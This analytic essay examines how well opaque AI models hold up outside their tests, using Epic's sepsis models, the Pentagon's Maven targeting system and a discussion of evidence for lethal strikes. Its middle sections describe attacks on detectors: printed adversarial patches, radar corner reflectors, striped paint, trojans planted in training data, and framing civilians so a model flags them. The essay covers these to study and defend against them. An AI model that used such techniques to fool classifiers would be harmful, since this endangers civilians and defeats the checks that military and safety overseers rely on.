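Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for patient records, released a model that scored hospital patients by their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who has the condition than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

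Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where its AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model detected 33% of patients with sepsis. It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

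The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 combines a change of hospital with a change of endpoint, so the model's failure in a new place, which people often cite, is only part of the explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and ignored any score produced after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

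*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the effect of changing hospitals. It pooled outside tests of the sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65. One included study covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. A single research group tested all nine, so a change of definition is unlikely to explain the spread. The model did worst in the two hospitals where sepsis was most common.

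Some models carry over better. Patel and colleagues also pooled tests of Epic's deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care. Its average AUROC was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 that Epic's own sites had reported, but the results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained this model on a standard clinical definition of sepsis and let each hospital tune it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. In each system, they chose the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

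| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model was more accurate than the old one at all four sites, which gives London's argument some support because the new model is also more opaque. The old model was a regression, a formula whose weights a person can in principle read, although Epic owned it. The new one combines many decision trees and is much harder to follow. But local tuning may account for much of the improvement. Every site had tuned the new model, so the study cannot show how it performs without tuning.

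Even after tuning, the results vary a lot between hospitals. A hospital that used another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms. The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, but its positive predictive value was lower there than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

Some of the variation comes from how hospitals operate rather than from biology. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the investigators excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour without one. That removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. How fast a hospital gets a blood count depends on its staff and its laboratory. A slow laboratory does not stop a drug from working, but it may leave a model that reads laboratory results without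 the data it needs.

The measured accuracy may also be a little too high. The study counted sepsis only when doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could prompt the orders that made it count as correct. This is less worrying because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch to the new model. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

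### Maven outside the desert

Maven is the main American example of a targeting model that has moved between wars. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it grew into the Maven Smart System, which puts information from many sources on one digital map.

Project Maven's early accuracy figures are hard to interpret, because a model can label most objects correctly and still be of little use to someone watching a screen. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that, a week after combat trials began, the first model identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. But Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the project, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that analysts who used the model early on in Somalia found it distracting and soon stopped. It processed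 each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it marked everything in view. After the project sent someone to help the analysts adjust it, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of them had seen.

In figures published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven was trained largely on data from deserts and did worse in other terrain. It had not necessarily become less accurate since the earlier 80% figure, because the objects and conditions may have been different. None of these figures includes the rate of false alarms, so they can't be used to work out how many of Maven's flags were correct.

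In February 2022, American forces in Europe set up a cell to find Russian targets with Maven and share what it found with Ukraine. Manson explains in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026) that the software, which had been used in the desert, was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The cell collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, after which the models began to find targets.

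Changing the sensor can affect a model's performance as much as changing the terrain. The project later adapted models made for satellite images to help drones recognise Chinese warships, and this sometimes worked. But on small unmanned boats, spray on the lens could make the model lose track of a ship, whereas a sailor would see that the lens was wet and wipe it.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model can get worse in conditions its tests leave out, even if its training data covers them. Suppose that developers train a model on images from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust the model to improve its test score, they fit it more closely to Europe, and it may get worse in the tropics. The paper gives examples but no measurements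 of this effect. The reasoning is sound, though, and it means that varied training data cannot replace varied tests.

Maven is now far more widely used than when these figures were published. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military had used to analyse data. This shows that the Pentagon finds Maven useful, but wide adoption is not evidence of accuracy, as the first Epic model showed. The 60% figure is too old to show whether Maven is more or less accurate today.

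### The same model among fewer fighters

As in the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, a smaller share of a model's flags are correct when real targets are rarer, even if the model has not changed. Suppose a hypothetical model screens 100,000 people for fighters, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. If 2,000 of them are fighters, it flags 1,800 people correctly and 980 wrongly, so 65% of its flags are correct. If the army then uses it to screen 100,000 people in a district with only 500 fighters, it flags 450 correctly and 995 wrongly, so only 31% are correct.

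An army could in principle notice this from the number of flags. If *f* is the share of people flagged, the share who are fighters is

*p* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the second district the model flags 1,445 people, or 1.445%. The formula correctly gives 0.5%. The army could work out that most of its flags are wrong without investigating anyone.

But this works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and specificity is an average over very different civilians. Suppose one civilian in 20 has habits that make the model more likely to flag them, such as moving around at night and changing phones, as an aid worker might. The model wrongly flags 10.5% of these people and 0.5% of everyone else, which averages 1%, so its specificity is 99%. Then the fighting gets worse, and more people flee, share phones and travel at odd hours, until this group makes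 up 15% of civilians. The model still wrongly flags the same share of each group, but its specificity has fallen to 98%.

| | 2,000 fighters | 500 fighters | 500 fighters, more civilians who look suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 1,800 | 450 | 450 |
| Civilians flagged | 980 | 995 | 1,990 |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 31% | 18% |

An army that still believed the specificity was 99% would apply the formula to the 2,440 flags in the last column and conclude that the district held about 1,600 fighters. It would expect 60% of the flags to be correct, when in fact only 18% are. Even a careful test from before the war would not have revealed this, because the war itself has made civilians look more like fighters.

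Positive predictive value could be much higher for drone boats searching for warships. Manson told Bateman that people developing these boats for a war in the Pacific reason that if civilian ships have had time to leave a section of sea, almost everything left in it is hostile, so a model that can detect only that something is there may be good enough. The positive predictive value is high mostly because so few civilian ships remain, and the model contributes little to it. The same model would be useless for choosing targets in a busy harbour.

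### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

Partial knowledge of a mechanism can be enough to predict a failure, as it was with the anti-radiation missile. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input. Anyone who knew this could predict that some alerts would come only after a doctor suspected an infection, and that the model would behave differently in a hospital where doctors prescribed antibiotics more freely.

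Manson gives a military example involving a much simpler machine. In Afghanistan in 2001, American troops were using a device to send a target's coordinates for a strike when its battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own location, and the missile hit the Americans. A test programme could easily have missed this, since testers tend to start with a full battery. An engineer who knew what the device did when it started up could have predicted the error without running a test.

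People know when some targeting systems will work poorly. A heat camera shows a tank because the tank is warmer or cooler than the ground, so operators know that the picture will fade when the two are at nearly the same temperature, as can happen around dawn and dusk. If an opaque model interprets the picture, operators do not know whether it relies on the heat of the engine, the outline of the turret or the tracks left in the sand. Each would cause different failures. A model that relies on tracks might miss a tank on a paved road and flag a bulldozer in a field.

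Such predictions can be wrong, as the doctors who suppressed extra heartbeats found out, so testers still have to check them. But the predictions help testers decide where to look, and Manson says that worst cases are too often "learned in the field".

### Restricting use to tested conditions

Defenders of the validation argument reasonably reply that testers can find out where a model fails without knowing why. Testers can try it in snow, sand, forest and rain, record where its accuracy falls below the tolerance level, and forbid its use there. London demands several data sets for the same purpose.

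A targeting model is hard to test in every combination of conditions because there are so many. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three sensors, three altitudes and three densities of civilian traffic make 540 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in one of them is below 1%, testers need about 300 trials without an error. Doing this for all 540 would take about 162,000 trials.

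In practice, testers would try only a sample of the combinations of conditions and assume that a model that works in snow and at high altitude also works in both at once. Engineers can justify such an assumption for a machine they understand, but for an opaque model it is a guess about the mechanism, which the reply was supposed to make unnecessary. Testers can reduce the guesswork by choosing combinations at random and checking whether the results follow a simple pattern. They will still test only the conditions they have thought to list, so they won't test for sea spray if nobody has listed it.

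Knowing the model's limits also helps only if the force stays within them. Medicine is not very strict about this, since American doctors may prescribe drugs for uses the FDA has not approved, and often do. But patients' bodies are alike, and a doctor can stop the drug. A force that uses its model beyond the tested limits usually has neither safeguard.

A force can follow a restriction if soldiers can check its conditions before each use and have another way to do the job when the conditions aren't met. A rule might limit a ship-recognition model to one type of camera, in daylight, on a stretch of water that patrols have confirmed is clear of civilian ships. Soldiers can check each of these conditions. If fog comes in, they can go back to human analysts. If the analysts are as much better than the model as the 2024 figures suggest, the main drawback of following the rule is that the work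 takes longer.

The restriction is much harder to obey when the force needs the model most. In Ukraine, the Americans found that their models did not suit the conditions and retrained them overnight. This was understandable, but the old test results no longer apply to a retrained model. A model trained on one long column of tanks may recognise that column and still mistake a tractor for a tank. To obey the restriction, the Americans would have had to test each new version before using it, while the column was still moving.

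Speed makes checking harder too. In its 2026 campaign against Iran, the United States struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Manson reports that Maven was in use, but adds that AI was not necessarily the reason for the number. Many teams work at once, so each has longer than 86 seconds per target, but a commander under that pressure is unlikely to ask whether anyone has tested the model at this altitude in this weather. Software could make the check instead for conditions that an instrument can measure, and withhold results when the camera, weather or place was outside the tested range.

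A rule that limits a model to tested conditions would not work for a model that ranks people, because soldiers could break it without ever finding out. No instrument measures what share of a district's men are fighters, or how many aid workers have started to travel at night, and both can change within a week. A hospital that worries about such changes can test its model locally, as Wong and colleagues recommend. Michigan's part of their study took four months, and its records then showed which patients had met the definition of sepsis. An army entering a new war does not have four quiet months for a test, and even afterwards it may not know which of the people its model flagged were fighters.

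## Opponents who try to defeat the model

Snow, sea spray and fighters spreading out more thinly can all make a targeting model less accurate without anyone intending it. An enemy, however, wants the model to fail, and its soldiers can repaint their trucks, build dummies or swap phones. If one trick doesn't work, they can try another.

Bipolar disorder did not change in response to Schou's published lithium results, so doctors could expect the next patients to respond much as the earlier ones had. A test of a targeting model on ordinary images also measures average performance, but in war the opponent chooses some of what the model sees and has a strong incentive to choose cases the model gets wrong.

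### Average and worst case

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the model gets a scene *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. An ordinary test estimates

average error = the average of *e*(*x*) over scenes as they normally occur.

Now let *S*(*x*) be every version of that scene that the enemy could produce with the time, money and materials it has, including the unchanged one. If the enemy knows exactly how the model will respond, the figure that matters is

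error under attack = the average, over the same scenes, of the largest *e*(*x*′) for any *x*′ in *S*(*x*).

The second figure counts a scene as an error if the model would misclassify even one version of it that is within the opponent's means. It is never lower than the first and may be far higher. Suppose an army can paint each truck in any of 20 ways, and the model independently recognises each version 95% of the time. Testers who paint trucks at random will correctly report 95%. But the chance that the model will miss at least one of a truck's 20 versions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An enemy that can find that version will get about 64 trucks in 100 past the model, compared with about five for an enemy that has to guess.

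In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) trained a model to find and name military vehicles in radar images. It scored 57% on a measure that combines the two tasks. They then added simulated corner reflectors, small metal shapes that show up on radar as bright spots. Reflectors scattered at random left the score at 57%, while reflectors on the vehicles cut it to 32%. Testing only random placement would have missed this drop.

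The gap between the two figures can be even wider if an enemy tampers with the model before it is tested. An enemy who alters the training data can plant a trojan, a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, explains that trojans stay dormant during normal testing. A sabotaged model could therefore score 95% in testing and still miss every vehicle that carries the trigger. Developers run this risk because they build on public data and other people's models, which no single organisation can fully vet.

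### Printed patterns on real cars

Researchers disagree about how much an enemy could do outdoors to defeat a model. Zhang and colleagues started with computer tests of a simple image classifier that was right 73% of the time. They altered the images to mislead it and varied how much the attacker knew.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything about the model | 8% |
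| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy did little to protect this model. An attacker who knew nothing about it could train a substitute, find images that fooled the substitute, and use them against the original. But the attack involved altering the image files directly, which an enemy could do only after breaking into the army's computers.

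The same team then tried printed patterns, with much less success. They designed patterns against three detection models that they knew completely. The patterns cut detection almost to nothing when the team added them digitally to the images. When the team attached printed versions to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, the patterns interfered with detection only at low altitude. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve them. The team concluded that a moving vehicle could not carry a pattern large enough to hide it from a distant aircraft.

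They also calculated that a pattern that fooled the model in 99% of video frames would still give the vehicle away every 3.3 seconds. This is too optimistic about the model, because it assumes that each frame is an independent chance to detect the vehicle. Successive frames look almost the same, so a pattern that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the next.

Newer experiments have gone better for the attacker. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put printed patterns on and around real cars and photographed the cars from above. The arrangement that worked best outdoors cut the detector's confidence that an object was present to between a fifth and about a third of the normal level. A different arrangement had worked best in simulation, so testers who rely on simulation may prepare for the wrong attack.

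*ARMOR* (2026) reports that a printed pattern was nearly as effective on a real car as its digital version. To test whether motion blur would spoil the pattern, the researchers used palm-sized model cars, because driving real ones fast in a small space would have been dangerous. Training a detector to resist such patterns helped considerably on the model cars. Its confidence was 0.59, compared with 0.23 for a detector with ordinary extra training and 0.11 for an undefended one.

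All three teams gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, which a real enemy may lack. The Jeep experiment shows that distance also protects a model, but this protection depends on the camera. A sharper camera should help the model recognise vehicles from higher up, but it will also make the enemy's pattern visible again.

### Striped trucks and dummy soldiers

In June 2026, Russian military trucks in occupied Ukraine began to appear in zebra stripes. According to experts in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, the paint is meant to confuse Ukrainian drones that use AI to find targets. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer, said a person can easily see through the disguise, but a model would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles. The Russians could then change the pattern, and a truck with black and white swirls had already turned up. A Ukrainian official said his side was continuously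 adapting too.

Cruder methods may also work. Photographs in 2023 showed Russian aircraft with tyres laid on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane.

UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reports that by November 2026 Russian troops were putting uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns on pick-up trucks beside supply roads. Simpson and Müller had chosen pick-ups with mounted guns as something an autonomous weapon could recognise. UNN adds that there is no reliable data on whether the dummies work. Miller's *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026) also reports the dummies, but it adds little confirmation because both articles use material from the same Telegram channel.

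Decoys can be worth their cost even if they fool defenders only briefly. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, cites media reports that half the drones in Russian swarms were unarmed decoys, which cost less than $10,000 each. A Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand dollars. Maurin served in Ukraine and now runs a company that makes decoys, so he has an interest in their success, but he acknowledges that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result".

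These reports are good evidence that soldiers guess what a model responds to and act on the guess within weeks, but not of how often the tricks work. The armies involved have reasons not to publish that figure.

People fall for tricks too. Maurin once pretended over the radio to be in a trench when his own side did not know who held it. Russian soldiers who were listening came out of a bunker to check, revealing that they held the trench. An army should therefore compare its model with analysts who face the same deception. Because the two fail in different ways, an analyst can correct a model confused by stripes that don't fool a person, but only if the analyst looks at the picture and not just the model's label.

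### Making civilians look like targets

Camouflage can endanger civilians even if the enemy only wants to hide. Military and civilian vehicles share the roads that Ukraine's drones attack. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not apply what it has learned to school buses. Developers who loosen a model so that it recognizes oddly painted military trucks make that error more likely.

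Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 vehicles on a road are military, and that a model flags 450 of them along with 95 civilian vehicles. The opponent then repaints its vehicles, and the model finds only 200 of them. The developers loosen the model until it finds 400, but it now also flags 475 civilian vehicles. A report that the model had recovered most of its sensitivity would be true, although more than half of its flags would now be wrong.

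An enemy may also want the model to select civilians as targets. Killing them can turn a population against the attacking army, drive away its allies and use up its weapons. If a model ranks people by their phone records, an armed group could try to make a rival's records, or a stranger's, resemble those of its own members. This would disrupt the group much less than hiding, which means giving up phones and habits that its fighters need. The law of war forbids using civilians as shields, but one side's breach does not release the other from its duty to protect them.

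Tests on ordinary civilians would not reveal this, and a later check could make the model look more accurate than before. Suppose a model flags 1,000 people, 900 of them fighters, and analysts correctly reject the other 100. The armed group then plants evidence against 300 civilians. The model flags 270 of them as well, and the analysts, using the same phone records, confirm all 270. The share of flags confirmed rises from 90% to about 92%, although only about 71% of the people flagged are fighters.

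| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Framed civilians flagged | 0 | 270 |
| Other civilians flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Positive predictive value that the analysts report | 90% | 92% |
| True positive predictive value | 90% | 71% |

The army would think that its model had improved. Only evidence that the group could not tamper with would reveal the deception.

### Bacteria as opponents

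Doctors who treat infections face a kind of adversary, because bacteria can evolve resistance to drugs. From 1993 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended ciprofloxacin for gonorrhoea, after trials had shown that a single dose cured nearly everyone. The results were accurate for the strains common at the time, but resistant strains then spread, and in 2007 the CDC withdrew the recommendation.

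The CDC noticed the resistance because it was monitoring for it. Since 1986, a network of clinics has regularly sent patient samples to laboratories, which measure how much of each drug it takes to stop the bacteria growing. Health authorities commonly change the recommended treatment once about 5% of samples are resistant. By 2007, well over 5% of American samples were resistant to ciprofloxacin.

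The CDC also stopped recommending ofloxacin and levofloxacin, without waiting for each to fail in patients. These drugs belong to the same family as ciprofloxacin and block the same bacterial enzymes, so a mutation that protects bacteria from one usually protects them from the others (cross-resistance). The CDC turned to cephalosporins, which attack the cell wall and are not affected by those mutations. Because doctors knew the mechanism, they could work out which drugs to give up and which to try next, but not how long the replacement would keep working. In 2012 the CDC had to stop recommending one of the cephalosporins, cefixime, as a first choice.

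An army could also treat its test results as temporary and keep checking them, but failures would be harder to notice. A patient whose treatment fails still has symptoms and may return to the clinic. A truck that the model misses drives on, and nobody learns of it unless a soldier or another sensor detects it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developers could write a software fix within days or weeks, but say that how long it takes to notice an attack depends on luck and on how often people do spot checks.

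Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic, but they can't plan to defeat it as an enemy can plan to defeat a targeting model. Resistance arises through chance mutations and genes acquired from other bacteria, and it spreads because the drug kills the bacteria that lack it. An enemy can read test reports and practise on a copy of the model. Bacteria also can't hold resistance in reserve, whereas an army that finds a weakness in peacetime can save it for the first day of a war, so months of surveillance will not have revealed it. Finally, resistance only stops an antibiotic from curing people, while an enemy can cause a strike on civilians by making them look like military targets.

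Drug testing in sport is closer to targeting, because some athletes and their suppliers plan how to evade the tests. In the early 2000s a few athletes used THG, a steroid that the standard tests did not detect. Those tests were accurate for the steroids they covered, but repeating them would not have found THG. In 2003 a coach sent the U.S. Anti-Doping Agency a used syringe, and a laboratory used it to identify the steroid and develop a test. Testers could then retest stored samples. An army can do the same by keeping its sensor recordings and reanalyzing them whenever it discovers a new trick.

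### Attacking the model before the enemy does

Defenders of the validation argument can reply that testing against an adversary is also empirical. An army can hire people to attack its model, count how often they succeed, repair the model and test it again. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take roughly this position. They say current testing has gaps, including vulnerability to attack, and want shared international standards to close them. They would still prioritise real-world performance over interpretability, which they consider poorly standardised for complex models.

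Retraining sometimes repairs a model that opponents have defeated. After the RAND team retrained its radar model on images with reflectors placed over the vehicles, the model's score rose from 32% to 56%, almost its original level.

Governments have started to test this way, though rather late. DARPA's *SABER* describes a programme to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, for AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones. DARPA says that researchers have mostly tried attacks on such systems under controlled conditions and that the systems' security risks in battle remain "largely unknown". The programme will run repeated exercises instead of a single check, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

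Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER programme, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people have concentrated too much on the model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team must consider several sensors together and will receive varying amounts of information about the system. Varying the information is sensible because it can show how much an enemy would gain from spying. Results may take a while, since Kitware (2026), a software company developing physical attacks for the programme, announced its two-year contract only in May 2026.

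ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that the US Army is training a target recognition system on images from varied environments so that it can find camouflaged targets. The Army also plans a live flight test in Arizona. The training should make the system harder to fool with familiar camouflage, but the flight test is weaker than SABER's unless someone is free to invent new camouflage during the trial.

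The difficulty with the reply is that a red team can test only the attacks it thinks of, and even clever engineers might well not have thought of tyres. The team's attacks are not a random sample of the enemy's, so a long run without an error does not put an upper limit on the error rate the way it would in an ordinary test. A successful attack reveals a real weakness, but 300 failures show only that this team failed with these methods.

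An army can narrow the gap by giving the red team more information than the enemy is likely to have, or by paying several teams that don't share ideas. For some models, mathematicians can prove that no change to an image below a stated size will alter the label. Such a proof covers every attack within the limit, including those nobody has imagined, and it doesn't require anyone to understand why the model assigned the label. But the limits are usually small, and painting stripes on an object changes its image by far more than they allow.

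Soldiers can be tricked too, so the requirement is still that *r*2 stay below *r*1 when the enemy is trying to deceive both the model and the soldiers it replaces. A red team can provide evidence about this for the attacks it tries. For other attacks, the army is relying on a judgement about how inventive the enemy will be.

### Whether explanation does better

Knowing what a model responds to can help testers think of attacks. RFE/RL suggests that a model trained on Russian vehicles might rely on green paint and the letter Z that many of them carry. An engineer who confirmed this could predict, without waiting for an enemy attack, that painting over the letter might hide a truck and that a farmer driving a green van with a Z on it might be in danger. Similarly, the CDC gave up levofloxacin because it knew what the drug had in common with ciprofloxacin.

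Reese and colleagues found that models often acquire such weaknesses without sabotage. A model may learn to associate cows with grass, for instance, because its training pictures showed them together. An enemy can exploit these "natural" trojans just as it would planted ones. The search methods the programme developed for planted trojans can also help find and fix natural ones.

The same programme shows that such searches guarantee little. One approach, which examines a model's internal numbers for signs of tampering, works best on small models that can be compared with others, and much less well on large, complex ones. Another, which works backwards to find the trigger, was more successful but needs far more computing. Methods that worked on images often failed on language. Even after finding a trojan, researchers could not be certain they had removed it completely.

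An explanation of a single output, such as a heat map of yesterday's image, also cannot show how the model will react to a paint scheme that nobody has designed yet. Such explanations may even help an enemy who obtains them to choose a paint scheme that defeats the model.

Fully understanding a system does not make it safe from attack. Zhang and colleagues compare military AI with the radio and radar of the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment. Knowing how radar worked did not stop the enemy from jamming it, but it helped engineers recognise what had gone wrong and design a remedy. The side that did this faster gained an advantage. If an enemy paints stripes on its trucks to fool an opaque model, the developers can also respond quickly, by retraining the model on pictures of striped trucks. But unless they know what the model learned from those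 pictures, they cannot tell whether it now recognises trucks under any paint or only recognises stripes.

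## Deciding to attack one target on evidence about many

Suppose an army has tested its targeting model against independent evidence, in the district where it is fighting and against an enemy that is trying to deceive it. Suppose also that 95% of the people the model flags are fighters. An officer must still decide whether to attack one particular flagged man, and the 95% figure describes the flagged people as a group.

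Doctors also routinely treat individual patients on evidence about groups. A trial may show that a drug helps 60 patients in 100, but not whether it will help the next patient.

### Trying a drug and launching a strike

A psychiatrist can largely find out whether lithium helps a particular patient by prescribing it, monitoring him and stopping if it doesn't help. The patient can also tell her things she couldn't have learned from any trial, such as that he keeps forgetting his tablets.

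None of this is possible once a missile has hit. The man cannot explain that he bought his phone second-hand last week, and the officer cannot undo the strike if she later learns this.

Doctors also make irreversible decisions, and they check the individual patient more carefully before they act. A surgeon waits for a biopsy before removing a breast that looks suspicious on a mammogram. The clot-dissolving drugs given to some stroke patients can kill a patient whose stroke came from a bleed, so doctors scan the patient's brain first, even though they have only a few hours to give the drug.

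An army can sometimes do something similar by watching a house with a drone for a day or, occasionally, by capturing a man and questioning him. But an officer has to learn before attacking everything that a psychiatrist can learn after prescribing. An army that uses a model to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it may be removing the only stage at which anyone could have noticed a mistake.

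### The prisoners in the yard

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about whether a statistic about a group can justify treating one member as guilty. One standard case comes from the law professor Charles Nesson, with the numbers changed here to suit the model. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 95 of them attack and kill a guard, while the other five refuse to join in. The only evidence is a video too blurred to show who did what. Prosecutors pick one prisoner at random and charge him with murder.

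The defendant is 95% likely to be guilty, yet most people think a court should not convict him. They would be much more willing to convict on the word of a guard who recognised him, although such witnesses may well be wrong more than one time in 20.

One explanation is that the statistic doesn't depend on what this prisoner did. If he were one of the five who stood back, the evidence against him would be the same, whereas a guard who saw him stand back would probably have said so. The philosopher David Enoch and his colleagues point out that if courts convicted people on such statistics, a prisoner would gain nothing by refusing to join an attack, because the court would convict him anyway. Similarly, if an army attacked every man in a village because 95% of them were fighters, a villager would be no safer for staying out of the war.

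Another philosopher, Martin Smith, explains the difference by considering what follows if the evidence is misleading. If the guard is wrong, something must have gone wrong, such as bad light or a grudge, and investigators can look for it. Nothing has gone wrong if the prisoner is one of the five innocent ones, because the evidence already implied that five of the hundred were innocent.

A targeting model differs somewhat from the blurred video because it uses data about the particular man. Whether it resembles the guard depends on what it responds to. Suppose it flags him because he lives in a street where most men are fighters. He would live there even if he were not a fighter, so this case is like the yard. Suppose instead that the model matches his voice to a recording of someone ordering an ambush. If he had not given the order, there would probably be no match. Both flags could come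 from models that are right 95% of the time. If the model is opaque and the officer sees only its score, she cannot tell which kind of evidence she has.

The comparison with a trial has limits because a court punishes a man for what he did, whereas an army attacks him to stop what he and his side will do next. People may defend themselves without courtroom proof, and a soldier who sees someone raise a rifle has to act on a probability. The example of the prisoners applies much better to a strike on a man asleep at home, when he threatens nobody at that moment and the army has time to find out more.

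### If all evidence is probabilistic

Some people think the distinction isn't real. They argue that the guard's word is also statistical evidence, since we believe him only because people who get a clear view of someone they know are usually right. Courts also convict people on DNA matches, whose weight depends on how rare the profile is in the population.

A strong practical argument supports this view. If informants are right 80% of the time and a model is right 95% of the time, an army that attacks 100 people on informants' word attacks 20 civilians, while one that relies on the model attacks five. Informants provide a better kind of evidence, but that would be little comfort to the 15 additional civilians attacked.

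If all evidence is probabilistic, the question about a 95% model becomes whether 95% is high enough. Let *p* be the probability that the man is a fighter, *G* the good done by killing him if he is, and *L* the harm done by killing him if he is not. Leaving bystanders aside, an attack does more good than harm on average only if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a model is right 95% of the time, the expected good of attacking outweighs the expected harm if killing a civilian is less than 19 times as bad as killing a fighter is good. Anyone who thinks it is 50 times as bad needs a model that is right more than 98% of the time. The tolerance level that Simpson and Müller considered, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, would require about 99%. So someone who is comfortable with statistical evidence may still have to reject the 95% model.

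Officers deciding whether to attack a man must also use everything they know about him in particular. Suppose the model flags 1,000 people. Of these, 900 have ordinary jobs, and 891 of them are fighters. The other 100 are policemen, and only 59 of them are fighters. The model is right about 95% of the people it flags, but an officer who learns that a flagged man is a policeman should put the probability that he is a fighter at 59%.

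The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example of this. A formula correctly predicts that a professor has a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Meehl also warned that people see such exceptions too readily and often do worse by overruling the formula.

With an opaque model, the officer also may not know whether the model's output already reflects the man's job. She should lower the 95% figure unless the model has accounted for his job and is still that accurate for policemen like him. A doctor whose patient has failing kidneys is better placed, because she knows how the kidneys handle lithium and can see that the average result does not apply.

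The two views disagree less in practice than they seem to. Suppose officers can run a further check on the 1,000 flagged people, which clears 80% of the civilians but also wrongly clears 10% of the fighters. The list then goes from 950 fighters and 50 civilians to 855 fighters and 10 civilians. The army gives up attacks on 95 fighters, at least for now, to spare 40 civilians. By the formula, the check is worth making if killing a civilian is more than about 2.4 times as bad as killing a fighter is good. Anyone troubled by the case of the prisoners would also want the check.

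The two views disagree only when no further check is possible. In that case, someone who thinks all evidence is probabilistic would allow the attack if 95% is above the threshold. Someone who thinks the court should acquit the prisoner would forbid it unless the flag depends on something this man did.

### Verification, doubt and proportionality

The law of war requires the further check whenever it can be made. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main duties:

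- People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it is.
- In case of doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.
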